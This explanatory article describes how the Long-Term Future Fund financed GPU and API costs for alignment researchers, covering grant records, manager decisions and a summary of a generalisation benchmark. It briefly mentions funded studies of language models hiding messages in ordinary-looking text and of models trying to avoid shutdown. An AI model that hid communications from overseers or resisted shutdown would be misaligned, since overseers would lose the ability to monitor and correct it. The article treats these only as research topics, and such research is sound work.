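# How the Long-Term Future Fund paid compute costs for independent alignment researchers

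## The fund, its public records and how it decided on grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made grants for work on global catastrophic risks, chiefly from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. It was one of four funds in EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many of LTFF's grants went to individual researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The fund started in 2017 and closed in 2026, when its managers stepped back and EA Funds opened a successor.

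Over those years EA Funds counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little under $43,000. LTFF spent $1.4 million in all of 2020, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), and about $10 million on some 250 grants in 2022, according to Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023). Nearly all the grants were for $1,000 or more, though one student received $500 for a laptop in June 2023. At the other end of the range, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, received $401,537 in April 2022.

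LTFF had no separate program for computing, so researchers who needed it included the cost in an ordinary application. The managers judged that cost along with the rest of the proposal.

This mattered most to people with no institution behind them. An employee of an AI company, or a doctoral student in a well-equipped department, can usually run experiments on machines that someone else pays for. A person working alone has to rent them, often while also trying to cover housing and food. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers said they hoped that, after the fund closed, there would still be a well-known place where individuals with early projects could apply at any time without an introduction. Larger funders seldom fill that role because, according to EA Funds, they work at a scale where assessing small grants, or replying within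 weeks, is rarely practical.

When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public in December 2020, Adam Gleave, then one of its managers, pointed out that employers avoid hiring people who might turn out either very good or very bad, because firing someone is painful. A grant lets such a person work for some months and build a portfolio. But Gleave doubted that many people do great work alone for long, and he wanted to know why no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially academia, and were more willing to fund independent research.

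Five volunteers ran the fund at that time: Gleave, Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal. Bergal became chair in 2021 and still held the role in September 2023, when the other permanent managers were Habryka, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, and there were also several guest managers. Parikh led the fund afterwards. Most of the managers had other jobs, partly because the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their week on the kind of work it paid for. One manager estimated that in 2023 the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff for about 250 grants a year.

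### What a computing budget buys

Compute is processing power for training or running AI models. Most of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The models that alignment researchers study often need more GPU memory than a home computer has, so researchers rent processors from a cloud company. They usually pay by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one processor for one hour. An experiment that uses eight processors for ten hours is billed as 80 GPU-hours.

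The other common cost is access to a model that runs only on its owner's machines. The researcher sends it text through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to query another) and pays by the token, a word or piece of a word. Companies usually charge different rates for text sent and text returned. If a study makes *N* queries, each sending *a* tokens at *p* per token and returning *b* tokens at *q* per token, it costs *N*(*ap* + *bq*).

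Researchers who want to retrain a model or look at its internal activity generally need the model's files and a rented GPU to run them on, but those testing how a commercial chatbot behaves can work through its API alone.

### From application to decision

*July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) announced that LTFF had replaced fixed application rounds with continuous applications. One manager took charge of each request as its primary investigator, and the depth of investigation varied by case. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, whose payout report covers May 2023 to March 2024, describe one of the more thorough investigations, for a $17,000 grant on the security of new biotechnology. Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a second specialist outside academia.

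Fund managers gave slightly different accounts of how many of them looked at an application. In the session that Zhang hosted in September 2023, one wrote that two or three did, with more for large or borderline grants. Another wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants at that time, and the chair then did a sanity check. These accounts are consistent if the chair was usually the second reader. Either way, a request for one or two thousand dollars of GPU time probably got one careful reading and a brief second check.

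The managers gave applications numerical ratings, but fundamentally they compared each one with the marginal grant, the weakest that the fund was still willing to make. Such a grant is about as good as the other uses of the same money. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for university tuition, for example, the managers compared him with the marginal graduates of MATS, a program that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors, and decided that he compared well. This process involved little calculation. The fund had no shared tool for rough cost-benefit estimates, and Zhang conceded in the 2023 session that more competent funders would have detailed figures for the value of their grants.

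When managers disagreed, they voted. The best-documented case is a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The grant's primary investigator strongly supported it. Two others who had studied it in detail doubted that it was good enough, because they worried that the group had taken on too many projects and that weak material might put newcomers off. The grant passed, which Zhang and colleagues explain by the fund's general tendency to pay when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They based this on hits-based giving, the view that a few great successes will account for most of a funder's impact, and thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of such a success than mild approval from everyone. The two doubters seem to have been more negative than neutral in this case, so the fund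 could approve a grant this way despite real objections.

The September 2023 session gave applicants no guidance on how much computing to ask for. The closest remark was about requests for an unusually high stipend "or other expense", on which the managers disagreed both in individual cases and on principle. One manager also recalled, without being sure of the figure, that Effective Ventures, the charity that then handled the fund's payments, preferred to avoid grants below about $2,000 because of the paperwork. That cannot have been a firm minimum, since LTFF made a $1,702 travel grant three months later. Applicants whose costs changed could email the managers or link to a document they could keep up to date, and grantees whose plans changed could return money.

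Stipends had a clearer standard. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Habryka's rule of thumb of industry pay minus 30 percent. He thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40 percent more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes, administration and other things an employer often takes care of. Compute would be one of those other things, though he did not mention it.

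### A funding bar that moved

The funding bar, the managers' term for how good a proposal had to be, depended on how much money the fund had. It rose at the end of 2022, when less money was available for projects of this kind after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants LTFF had made earlier that year.

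The fund then ran short of cash. Applications had climbed from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. LTFF was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on July 3 it had roughly $993,000 left. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had cleared the fund's bar for funding. They raised the bar several more times, until it peaked around September 2023. They also published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which used invented but representative grants to show donors what the fund could and could not support at different levels of fundraising. Alignment researchers fared better than most applicants in these months because the managers had decided to direct nearly all the remaining money to alignment.

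New donations brought the funding bar back down. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their report in 2024, it was at about its early 2023 level, still higher than for most of 2022. A computing request that failed in September 2023 might therefore have succeeded eighteen months earlier or six months later.

In 2024, by contrast, the managers became stricter about grants for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations a neural network carries out internally. They still thought well of the work and described the change as mild to moderate. They reasoned that an extra dollar from LTFF would achieve less in this field because other organisations had begun to fund and hire in it, partly as a result of advances by LTFF's own grantees. They also hoped to steer people towards other lines of research. Several of the grants with a named computing budget were for interpretability,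 so the change was directly relevant to this kind of spending.

### Two public records and their gaps

The two public records of what LTFF paid for are its payout reports and EA Funds' *Grants Database*. In the payout reports, managers listed the grants from a given period and explained some of them. The database is a searchable list, downloadable as a spreadsheet, of 1,591 grants made by all four EA Funds between 2017 and 2025. Each entry gives the recipient, amount, date and a line on the purpose.

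Neither record is complete. In 2021 LTFF made public reports optional for its grantees and let them read what managers had written about them before publication. For the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. For the next eleven months, 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, did the same, and another 25, who together received $790,251, asked to be listed anonymously. One anonymous entry is a $275,000 grant for an interpretability platform, whose stated costs include compute, and outsiders have no way to learn what came of it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a copy of the April 2023 report on a discussion forum, lists a $1,500 grant as anonymous where the version on the fund's own site names the grantee, and names the grantee for a $65,000 grant that the fund's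 site lists as anonymous.

The public records do not include rejected applications. Between January 2022 and April 2023, LTFF accepted 37.4 percent of the applications it received, a total that includes those it rejected immediately, so nearly two thirds of the requests from that period are missing from the records. It is therefore impossible to tell from them how often managers rejected a proposal because its computing budget was too large.

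For May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues explained only seven grants at length, and warned that these were probably unrepresentative. The rest have a sentence or two, usually copied from the application form and occasionally adjusted by a manager. Applicants describe their budgets inconsistently. One writes "stipend and compute", while another with the same costs mentions only the research question.

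The fund's database and payout report differ on a grant to Nicky Pochinkov, an independent researcher working on how language models organise their abilities and goals. The database entry is for about $70,000 and includes compute expenses. The payout report lists $71,695, awarded in October 2023, and mentions only a twelve-month stipend. These are almost certainly the same grant, since the two records often give slightly different sums. Aidan Ewart's stipend for part-time interpretability research, for instance, is $7,700 in the database and $7,929 in the payout report. A reader who had only the payout report would conclude that LTFF paid only for Pochinkov's time. He also had a separate grant of $50,000 from September 2022.

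Other entries probably also include computing costs without listing them. In September 2022 an anonymous grantee received $50,000 to set up experiments on strategic behaviour in large language models. The work would almost certainly have needed GPU time or API access, but the entry mentions neither. In June 2023 another anonymous grantee received $5,000 for "research expenses", which may have included compute. Counting the entries that mention compute therefore gives only a minimum for the number of grants that paid for it. The amounts spent on compute are even harder to determine, because most entries that list it alongside a stipend give one figure for both.

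## Grants that paid only for computing

A few of LTFF's recorded grants paid only for computing, so the amount of each grant is also its computing budget. The public entries for May 2023 to March 2024 include three, to Joshua Clymer, Felix Binder and Scott Viteri. These totaled $13,500, about a quarter of a percent of what LTFF paid out in those eleven months. The list for the previous sixteen months includes one, to Andrei Alexandru. Of these four grants, LTFF published its reasons only for Clymer's.

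### Joshua Clymer's $1,500

Clymer received $1,500 to rent A100s, a type of Nvidia GPU built for data centres. He wanted to test whether language models that learn to follow instructions in one setting still follow them in very different ones. He had worked in communications and in building up the AI safety field, but this was his first technical safety project, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. LTFF's eligibility criteria, which Bergal and colleagues published, required applicants to show that they had the skills for the work, but accepted an exceptional application in place of experience or credentials.

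The project addressed a weakness in how companies train language models. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as they can tell which answer is better. On harder questions, a model might learn to give answers that merely look right to them. Clymer proposed to study this with "sandwiching", which uses tasks where the model knows more than a layperson but less than an expert. The model trains on data from the layperson, who cannot reliably judge its work, and an expert then checks how well it does.

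The managers were excited about the proposal because it was cheap and tractable and dealt with an obvious difficulty in alignment. It was cheap by the standards of that period, when the average grant was about $38,000. Zhang and colleagues do not explain "tractable", but the project needed only existing models and modest amounts of data, and a small team could finish it. They also mention Clymer's view that training models to follow general instructions might be a way to align systems whose designers have specified the rewards badly. The managers could approve the grant without sharing that view, because evidence that such training fails would also have been useful.

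### What the experiments found

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, kept the purpose of sandwiching but used datasets in place of laypeople and experts. They assembled 69 pairs of datasets, trained a model on the first of each pair and tested it on the second. Because the answers in both datasets were known, they could measure how well the training carried over. They treated the result as a rough guide to cases where nobody knows the answer.

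The study used reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. The team built them from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. If two answers to the same instruction score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the model's probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time.

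In many of the pairs, the second dataset was very different from the first, and the models often did well on these. After training on Python programming, the largest model, LLaMA-30B, picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time. The team designed other pairs to expose particular mistakes, and the models did much worse on them. For example, after training on ordinary instructions, models often picked a plainly disobedient answer if the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying.

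LLaMA-30B was right 66 percent of the time on average across all the pairs, but it agreed 70 percent of the time with a crude rule that picks the answer to which the original model assigns the higher probability. The team concluded that the models had learned to favour answers that resemble internet text rather than to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. The team was less sure why this had happened. If the models had learned the crude rule from their training data, they should have relied on it more where it had worked better in training, but that correlation was weak (*r* = 0.2).

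A low score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge for a task. To allow for this, the team trained the model separately on up to 650 examples of the same kind as the test. *Elicitation* is *S*/*T* and *differential elicitation* is (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, where *S* is the model's accuracy after training on the first dataset only, *T* is its accuracy after the separate training, and *Z* is the accuracy of the crude rule. For one pair, the team trained the model on programming and tested it on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. *S* was 58.8 percent, *Z* 40.7 percent and *T* 93.9 percent, so elicitation was 63 percent and differential elicitation was 19 percent.

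Fifteen of the most difficult pairs became a public benchmark, which Clymer and colleagues used to compare seven ways of adapting a model. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones, averaged 12 percent differential elicitation, compared with 4 percent for the standard method and a ceiling of about 48 percent. On six of the fifteen pairs, even the best method barely beat chance or did worse than chance.

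Models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks had mixed results on hard ones. LLaMA-30B, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75 percent on much harder ones, but going from easy to harder programming problems was difficult enough to be included in the benchmark. The worst failures came from the pairs designed to catch particular mistakes. The fund's summary, by Zhang and colleagues, is therefore slightly wrong to say that models trained on easy tasks do not naturally follow instructions on hard ones.

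### How far $1,500 goes

Dividing a grant by the hourly price of a GPU gives the number of GPU-hours it can buy. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an A100, $1,500 buys 750 GPU-hours, enough to run one GPU continuously for a month or eight for just under four days. At $4 an hour, the same grant buys 375. In practice, researchers get less out of the money because they also pay for failed runs and for time spent fixing code on a rented machine.

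Clymer and colleagues do not report how many GPU-hours they used, but their training settings allow a rough estimate. A standard training run had 100 steps of 32 examples each, or 3,200 examples. If each example contains two answers and totals 600 tokens, the model processes about 1.9 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations for a model with 30 billion parameters. An A100 working at a third of its peak speed does about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and would finish in about an hour. Even if each run took three hours, 750 GPU-hours would cover 250 runs of the largest model, so the grant could plausibly have paid for most of the main experiments.

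The team also saved money by compressing the models. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, LLaMA-30B takes about 60 gigabytes of memory. They stored it at four bits per parameter, or about 15 gigabytes, which fits easily on one A100. They thought this probably lowered accuracy by about 5 percent.

They could have spent even less by using only smaller models. Across the 69 pairs, results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA correlated at 0.95 with those for LLaMA-30B, and results for the 7-billion-parameter version at 0.90. A researcher with a few hundred dollars could therefore have learned much the same about which pairs are difficult. The larger model was needed to answer another of the paper's questions, whether generalisation improves with size. Generalisation did improve on the pairs that were merely very different, but on average not on the ones designed to expose mistakes.

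The paper cost far more than $1,500 in total. The grant's stated purpose was only to rent GPUs, but the project also used ChatGPT to write 24 of the 68 datasets outright and GPT-4 to filter them. The largest cost was surely the labour of the four people who did the work. Clymer and two co-authors were at Columbia University. The other, Garrett Baker, is very probably the Garrett Baker who received $96,000 from LTFF in October 2022 for twelve months of alignment research. If so, the fund also paid for some of the labour, through a grant with no visible connection to this one. The paper has no acknowledgements section, so the evidence linking it to the fund comes from the payout report.

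### The other grants

In November 2023 Binder received $2,000 for an experiment on how language models might come to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Viteri received $10,000 that month for a year of computing. He was developing a training technique that gives language models an incentive to behave in ways that benefit others, and he hoped for a proof of concept strong enough to convince OpenAI or Anthropic to use the technique in their next large training run. At $2 an hour, his grant would rent one GPU for a little over half the year, so he would have had to demonstrate the technique on models much smaller than theirs.

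Alexandru's February 2023 grant provided $11,300 to fine-tune language models for "an interpretability challenge". The entry does not specify whether he was taking part in a challenge or creating one for others. Neither payout report includes the outcomes of the grants to Alexandru, Binder or Viteri.

The evidence is weaker for a grant to Lewis Hammond, a researcher at Oxford. A third-party list of grants gives $86,600 for a comparison of scalable oversight protocols, which are procedures for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but neither payout report lists the grant under his name. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) may have come from the grant, since its subject is closely related, but that alone does not establish who paid for the work. The paper examines how a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve a task with help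 from stronger provers that it cannot trust. It describes existing and new protocols within one framework, compares them in theory, and tests them on a toy problem about whether two networks have the same structure and on checking computer code with large language models.

*Grants*, the ARM Fund's list of earlier LTFF grants, includes two more for compute. The ARM Fund is a newer fund for AI risk that started in December 2023. Akbir Khan of University College London received $55,000 for experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. David Krueger received $200,000 to set up computing for a research group at the University of Cambridge.

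| Recipient | Sum | Work | GPU-hours at $2 |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Joshua Clymer | $1,500 | Benchmark of instruction-following | 750 |
| Felix Binder | $2,000 | Hidden messages in model text | 1,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | Training for prosocial behaviour | 5,000 |
| Andrei Alexandru | $11,300 | Models for an interpretability challenge | 5,650 |
| Akbir Khan | $55,000 | Debate experiments | 27,500 |
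| Lewis Hammond | $86,600 | Comparison of oversight protocols | 43,300 |
| David Krueger | $200,000 | Computing for a university group | 100,000 |

The hours only put the grants on a common scale, since some recipients may have spent part of the money on API access. Krueger's grant also had to cover a whole group. But Khan and Hammond each had a single project, and the kind of experiment probably explains much of the difference between their sums and Clymer's. Clymer's team could train one model at a time on a few hundred short examples. In a debate, several models exchange arguments, and each usually has to read everything that came before. If each of *k* turns adds *L* tokens, the debaters read *Lk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading. Comparing protocols means repeating this for every protocol and every task.

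LTFF also paid for computers that researchers could keep. In 2022, Josiah Lopez-Wild received $2,500 for a new computer, while Tim Farrelly received $3,900 and Peter Barnett $4,099 for equipment. These machines would have remained useful after the project, but at that price they were unlikely to run a model as large as LLaMA-30B comfortably.

### When a small sum matters

The value of a computing grant depends on what the researcher would have done without it. If a completed project is worth *V*, and a grant of *c* dollars raises its chance of completion from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the grant's expected value per dollar is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V*/*c*. Cheap proposals are attractive because a small *c* makes this ratio look high, but small sums are also the easiest to find elsewhere. If the researcher would otherwise have used savings or a university's machines, *p*₀ is close to *p*₁ and the grant mostly changes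 who pays.

A small grant is most likely to determine whether an experiment gets run when the researcher has a worked-out design and the time to carry it out, but no machines. Clymer may have been in that position despite his Columbia affiliation, since universities do not always give students much GPU time. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss what he would have done without the $1,500.

Managers did consider this question for some other grants. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, expected that without LTFF's $50,000 the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job. Caleb Parikh was more sceptical about a $72,827 grant for a workshop run by Conjecture, an AI company. An organisation with flexible funds can ask donors to pay for its most attractive project and then move its own money to something less valuable. Partly for this reason, Parikh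 judged the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been. This concern applies more to computing grants for an established research group than to those for a student with one experiment and no budget.

The price in a computing request was easier to assess than the size of a stipend. For a stipend, managers commonly had to estimate what the applicant could earn in industry, and they were more willing to lower a request than to raise it. Cloud companies publish their prices, so a manager could check an hourly rate in minutes. Judging whether an experiment needs 750 GPU-hours or 7,500 takes more expertise. A mistake about this in a request as small as Clymer's would have cost the fund little, which may be another reason cheap proposals appealed to the managers.

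His success is still a poor guide to how such requests usually fared. LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications in that period, or 19.3 percent, about half the rate of the previous sixteen months. Zhang and colleagues chose which grants to highlight, and they finished their account of this one after the paper came out, so they already knew the project had produced something. The managers may have turned down many other cheap, tractable proposals. The entries for Binder and Viteri are little help because they don't include the managers' reasons for approving the grants.

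## Stipends and team grants with a computing budget

LTFF often covered a researcher's living costs and GPU time with a single grant. For May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues list eight grants whose descriptions mention compute. They total $466,500, but only $23,500 is identifiable as a computing budget. Of that, $13,500 was in the grants to Clymer, Binder and Viteri, and $10,000 was in a grant to Yuxiao Li. The rest of the $466,500 went to stipends, contractors, office costs and an unknown amount of further computing.

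### Yuxiao Li's $45,000

Li's January 2024 grant for independent interpretability research provided a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for compute, the clearest split between pay and computing in the known record. Compute made up 22 percent of the total. At the illustrative price of $2 an hour, $10,000 rents one GPU for 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months of continuous use.

The entry calls the research "inference-based". In machine learning, inference usually means running a trained model, which takes about two calculations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. If Li meant this, the budget could have paid for a lot of inference. In 5,000 hours, an A100 working at a third of its peak speed could process about 130 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. But the word can also refer to statistical inference, and the entry is too short to show which Li meant.

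The entry also omits how long the stipend was meant to last. In July 2023, Sviatoslav Chalnev, another independent interpretability researcher, received $35,000 for six months. If Li's stipend also covered six months, the computing budget was about $1,700 a month.

Zhang and colleagues give similar breakdowns for two grants that had little to do with experiments. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, received $71,000 as a stipend and $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Alignment Ecosystem Development received $66,000 for stipends and about $33,000 for software and other costs. The managers evidently had itemised budgets for some applications, so the single figure in most entries may be due more to how LTFF published its grants than to what applicants told it.

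### Grants to individuals and pairs

Seven other grants to individuals or pairs combined compute with a stipend or other costs.

| Recipient | Sum | Computing cost named |
|---|---:|---|
| Simon Lermen | $13,000 | Compute expenses |
| Mikhail Baranchuk | about $13,000 | Cloud credits |
| Nikiforos Pittaras | about $14,000 | Compute |
| David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi | about $26,000 | Compute |
| Keith Wynroe | about $37,000 | Compute |
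| Paul Bricman | about $50,000 | Compute |
| David Udell | $80,000 | Compute budget |

These grants total about $233,000. The median is $26,000, but that grant was for two people, and five of the eight recipients received $14,000 or less each. Lermen's grant, from May 2023, funded three months of work on whether language models try to avoid being shut down and on using them as tools for alignment research. Bricman's and Udell's grants were each for a year, and Udell's dates from December 2023.

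The payout report gives the sums for Lermen and Udell. The rounded sums come from a third-party list, and only Bricman's has a documented check against the source data. That was an automated check from 2026, reported in *Grant* on Longterm Wiki, a website that catalogues grants. It matched his name and amount to a row in a saved copy of the data. The copy had 1,628 rows, so it differs somewhat from the version on EA Funds' public page, which shows a count of 1,591 grants.

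Subtracting a normal stipend from the total doesn't give a reliable estimate of the compute in these grants, because LTFF's stipends varied so much. In the same payout report, Sienka Dounia has a three-month stipend of $8,500 and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski one of $27,892, and neither entry mentions compute. Subtracting Dounia's stipend from Lermen's $13,000 would leave $4,500 for computing, but Dombrowski's stipend is larger than Lermen's whole grant. Small differences in assumed living costs also change the estimate a lot. If Lermen lived on $4,000 a month, he had $1,000 left for compute, and if he lived on $3,000, he had $4,000.

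Udell's grant has the same problem. His $80,000 for a year of full-time research included compute, but Logan Strohl received the same amount the next month as a one-year stipend alone. Udell may have accepted lower pay to leave money for experiments, or he may have needed very little GPU time. At Li's 22 percent, Udell's computing budget would be about $17,800, but a single grant is a poor basis for that estimate.

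Bricman's project was on debate between language models, and LTFF funded several projects on this subject in different ways. Akbir Khan received $55,000 for compute for his debate experiments, more than Bricman's entire grant for a year, stipend included. Ossian Labs received $55,260 in August 2023 to study debate as a way to check the work of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 in March 2024 for four months of testing debate on simple mathematics problems. Neither of the last two entries mentions compute, though both projects probably needed it. Bricman may have used smaller models than Khan or run far fewer debates, but the difference in their funding could also come from how they wrote their applications.

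Some of the best-known technical work LTFF funded came from stipends with no stated computing budget. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and also supported his collaborator Hoagy Cunningham. They worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activity accurately while using as few features as possible from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. The work required GPUs, but the entries for Smith and Cunningham don't list any.

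Zhang's impression was that this line of work, by independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic, included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed about the independent researchers' part in it, arguing that Anthropic's study was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming. Anthropic could run much larger experiments, which may help explain the difference, though Zhang does not mention computing when relaying the objection.

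### Grants to teams

The best account of why LTFF paid for computing concerns a university group. In 2021 the fund approved up to $200,000 for David Krueger, a new faculty member in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. The ARM Fund's list describes this as a computing grant, but LTFF's own May 2021 report says it was for computing resources and researcher salaries. Krueger planned to use the grant to support doctoral students, so he probably had much less than $200,000 for machines.

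Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, found that the lab had only about two GPUs per student, scattered among many small servers and workstations. A student there told him that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. Scattered GPUs are less useful than the same number in one machine, because a large model may need several with fast connections between them. Gleave did not explain why a leading university had so little equipment or how it normally paid for such equipment. He did say that scholarships for international students in the UK were limited and that Krueger's appointment had come after many of that year's deadlines.

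LTFF let Krueger decide how to divide the money. Gleave thought the main risk was that Krueger might spend it in ways the fund would regret, such as on a student it would not have chosen to support. But unrestricted funding allowed Krueger to make quick offers to students who had short deadlines from other universities. Krueger also had a strong incentive to recruit well, and Gleave doubted that LTFF could judge the applicants better than Krueger could. Gleave concluded that these considerations strongly favoured unrestricted funding.

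His argument was about students, but it applies at least as well to GPUs. The two expenses depend on each other, since adding students without adding GPUs makes the shortage worse. A fund manager outside the lab would have found it hard to decide in advance how much to spend on each.

The grant might also have cost LTFF as little as $80,000 instead of $200,000. The managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on long-term risks, to want to support Krueger too, and the two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any grant it made to him would go to LTFF instead. Gleave thought the grant's short-term effects only barely justified funding it. He thought the largest possible benefit was that an academic lab might draw in AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism.

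Two team grants from 2024 have much shorter explanations. In February, Effective Altruism Israel received $40,000 for MentaLeap, a group of more than 100 neuroscientists, AI researchers and cybersecurity experts. The money had to cover office rent, leadership and food as well as compute. Even if MentaLeap had spent all of it on GPUs at $2 an hour, it would have bought at most 200 hours per member.

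The other grant, made in March, gave an anonymous recipient $275,000 for an interpretability research platform for language models. It covered a stipend, compute and contractors. It is the largest grant that Zhang and colleagues list for that period, despite the managers' stricter approach to mechanistic interpretability. If the platform runs models for outside users, its computing costs would rise with the number of users and continue as long as it stayed open, so a one-time grant would be poorly suited to covering them.

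The sum may not be final. The 25 anonymous grants in the payout report add up to just over $1 million, but Zhang and colleagues give the total as $790,251 and do not explain the difference. Some recipients may have received less than the amount listed, or the total may leave out some late grants.

### Evidence from 2019, 2020 and 2025

There is little evidence of computing grants from LTFF's earlier years. Compute does not appear in the one-line entries for 2019 and 2020, and in the May 2021 list it appears only in Krueger's. Several other grants in that list funded theoretical work that needed little computing, such as Alexander Turner's attempt to formalise how an AI system could avoid side effects. Some early grants may still have paid for equipment. An anonymous Oxford doctoral student whom LTFF first supported in August 2019 received another $41,869 in 2021, partly for home office equipment,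 meal replacements and a cleaner.

Gleave justified that student's grant by the working time it would free up. He estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and weakly in favour of paying $100, but he would lean against paying $200.

These figures can also be used to value computing, although Gleave did not use them that way. If a student loses three hours a week waiting for a shared GPU, the time lost over 50 weeks is worth $7,500 at Gleave's lowest price, enough to rent a GPU for 3,750 hours at $2 an hour. This estimate leaves out experiments that the student could not run at all on the shared machine, which might matter more than the lost time.

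There is also little evidence for 2025. EA Funds' database includes grants from that year, but every computing grant with an award date in LTFF's payout reports is from 2024 or earlier. This does not mean the fund stopped paying for compute, since much of the detail about earlier grants comes from those reports.

### What the dates mean

Li's grant is dated April 2023 in the database and January 2024 in the payout report. EA Funds labels the database date "Funding date" and describes the database as a list of grants it has recommended. A recommendation could come well before a payment. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues counted $13.0 million in recommended grants but $12.16 million paid out, and a $220,000 grant to Turner had been approved but not paid when they wrote.

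The database date may also stand for a whole quarter. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) assigns 34 grants to a "2021 Q4 grant cycle", even though LTFF had paid some of them as early as the summer. If the database uses similar labels, "April 2023" could mean any time in the second quarter of that year. Li might then have applied in that quarter and received a decision months later.

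The payout report's "award date" is probably closer to when the recipient could count on the money, but its meaning is not entirely clear either. Zhang and colleagues covered grants up to March 31, 2024, yet ten entries have an award date in April. The award date therefore seems to come after whatever event placed a grant in the reporting period, possibly the managers' decision.

The dates suggest that Li waited six to ten months from application or approval to award. That would have been unusually long by earlier standards. Bergal and colleagues put the median response time at 29 days for the sixteen months to April 2023, though a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The most likely cause is LTFF's cash shortage in mid-2023, when the managers were holding back grants. A clerical error in one of the dates would also explain the gap.

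A long wait affects computing and living costs differently. Rent and food bills arrive every month, so an applicant has to pay them from savings or take other work. The applicant can buy GPU time later, and it may get cheaper. If the hourly price fell from $2 to $1.50 during the delay, Li's $10,000 would buy about 6,700 GPU-hours instead of 5,000. But the experiment might lose value in the meantime if another team published the same result or new models made the planned ones uninteresting. If the newer models were larger, the researcher might also need several GPUs instead of one, which could cancel the saving from lower prices.

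Applicants sometimes found other money while they waited. The researcher who received $17,000 for work on biotechnology security had asked for a full year's stipend, but during LTFF's evaluation another funder agreed to cover most of the year, so LTFF paid only the difference. Similarly, someone waiting for a computing budget could get free credits from a cloud company and ask LTFF for less, if the application allowed changes to the budget.

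LTFF also made a few grants after the work was finished. In October 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for a past study of what goes wrong when an optimiser pursues an imperfect measure of its goal. A retroactive grant removes the delay before a project starts, but only for people who can pay the costs themselves in the meantime. Paying up front is harder with computing, because the cloud company charges for the GPUs whether or not a grant arrives.

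### Combining the costs or keeping them separate

A combined grant saves effort because the researcher writes one application and the managers assess the person and the experiment together, which makes sense because neither is much use without the other. The researcher can also move money as the project changes. If an early test shows a small model is good enough, the unused GPU money can pay for another month of work. Gleave makes essentially the same argument for giving Krueger unrestricted funding, which is that the person doing the work learns things the funder could not have known when it approved the budget.

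This freedom matters most when the cost of an experiment is uncertain, as it often is. A project might need 500 GPU-hours if the first method works and 5,000 if it doesn't. With a fixed computing budget, the researcher must either ask for the larger amount and perhaps return most of it, or ask for the smaller amount and risk running out.

The same freedom creates a conflict for someone living on the grant. When one grant covers both computing and personal income, every dollar spent on computing reduces the researcher's income. Researchers may therefore run too few experiments or choose questions that are cheap to study. With a separate computing budget, they have no personal reason to economise and may waste GPU time. For a small grant, running too few experiments is probably worse, because the stipend is usually the larger cost, and part of it is wasted if the researcher cannot afford to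 test an idea.

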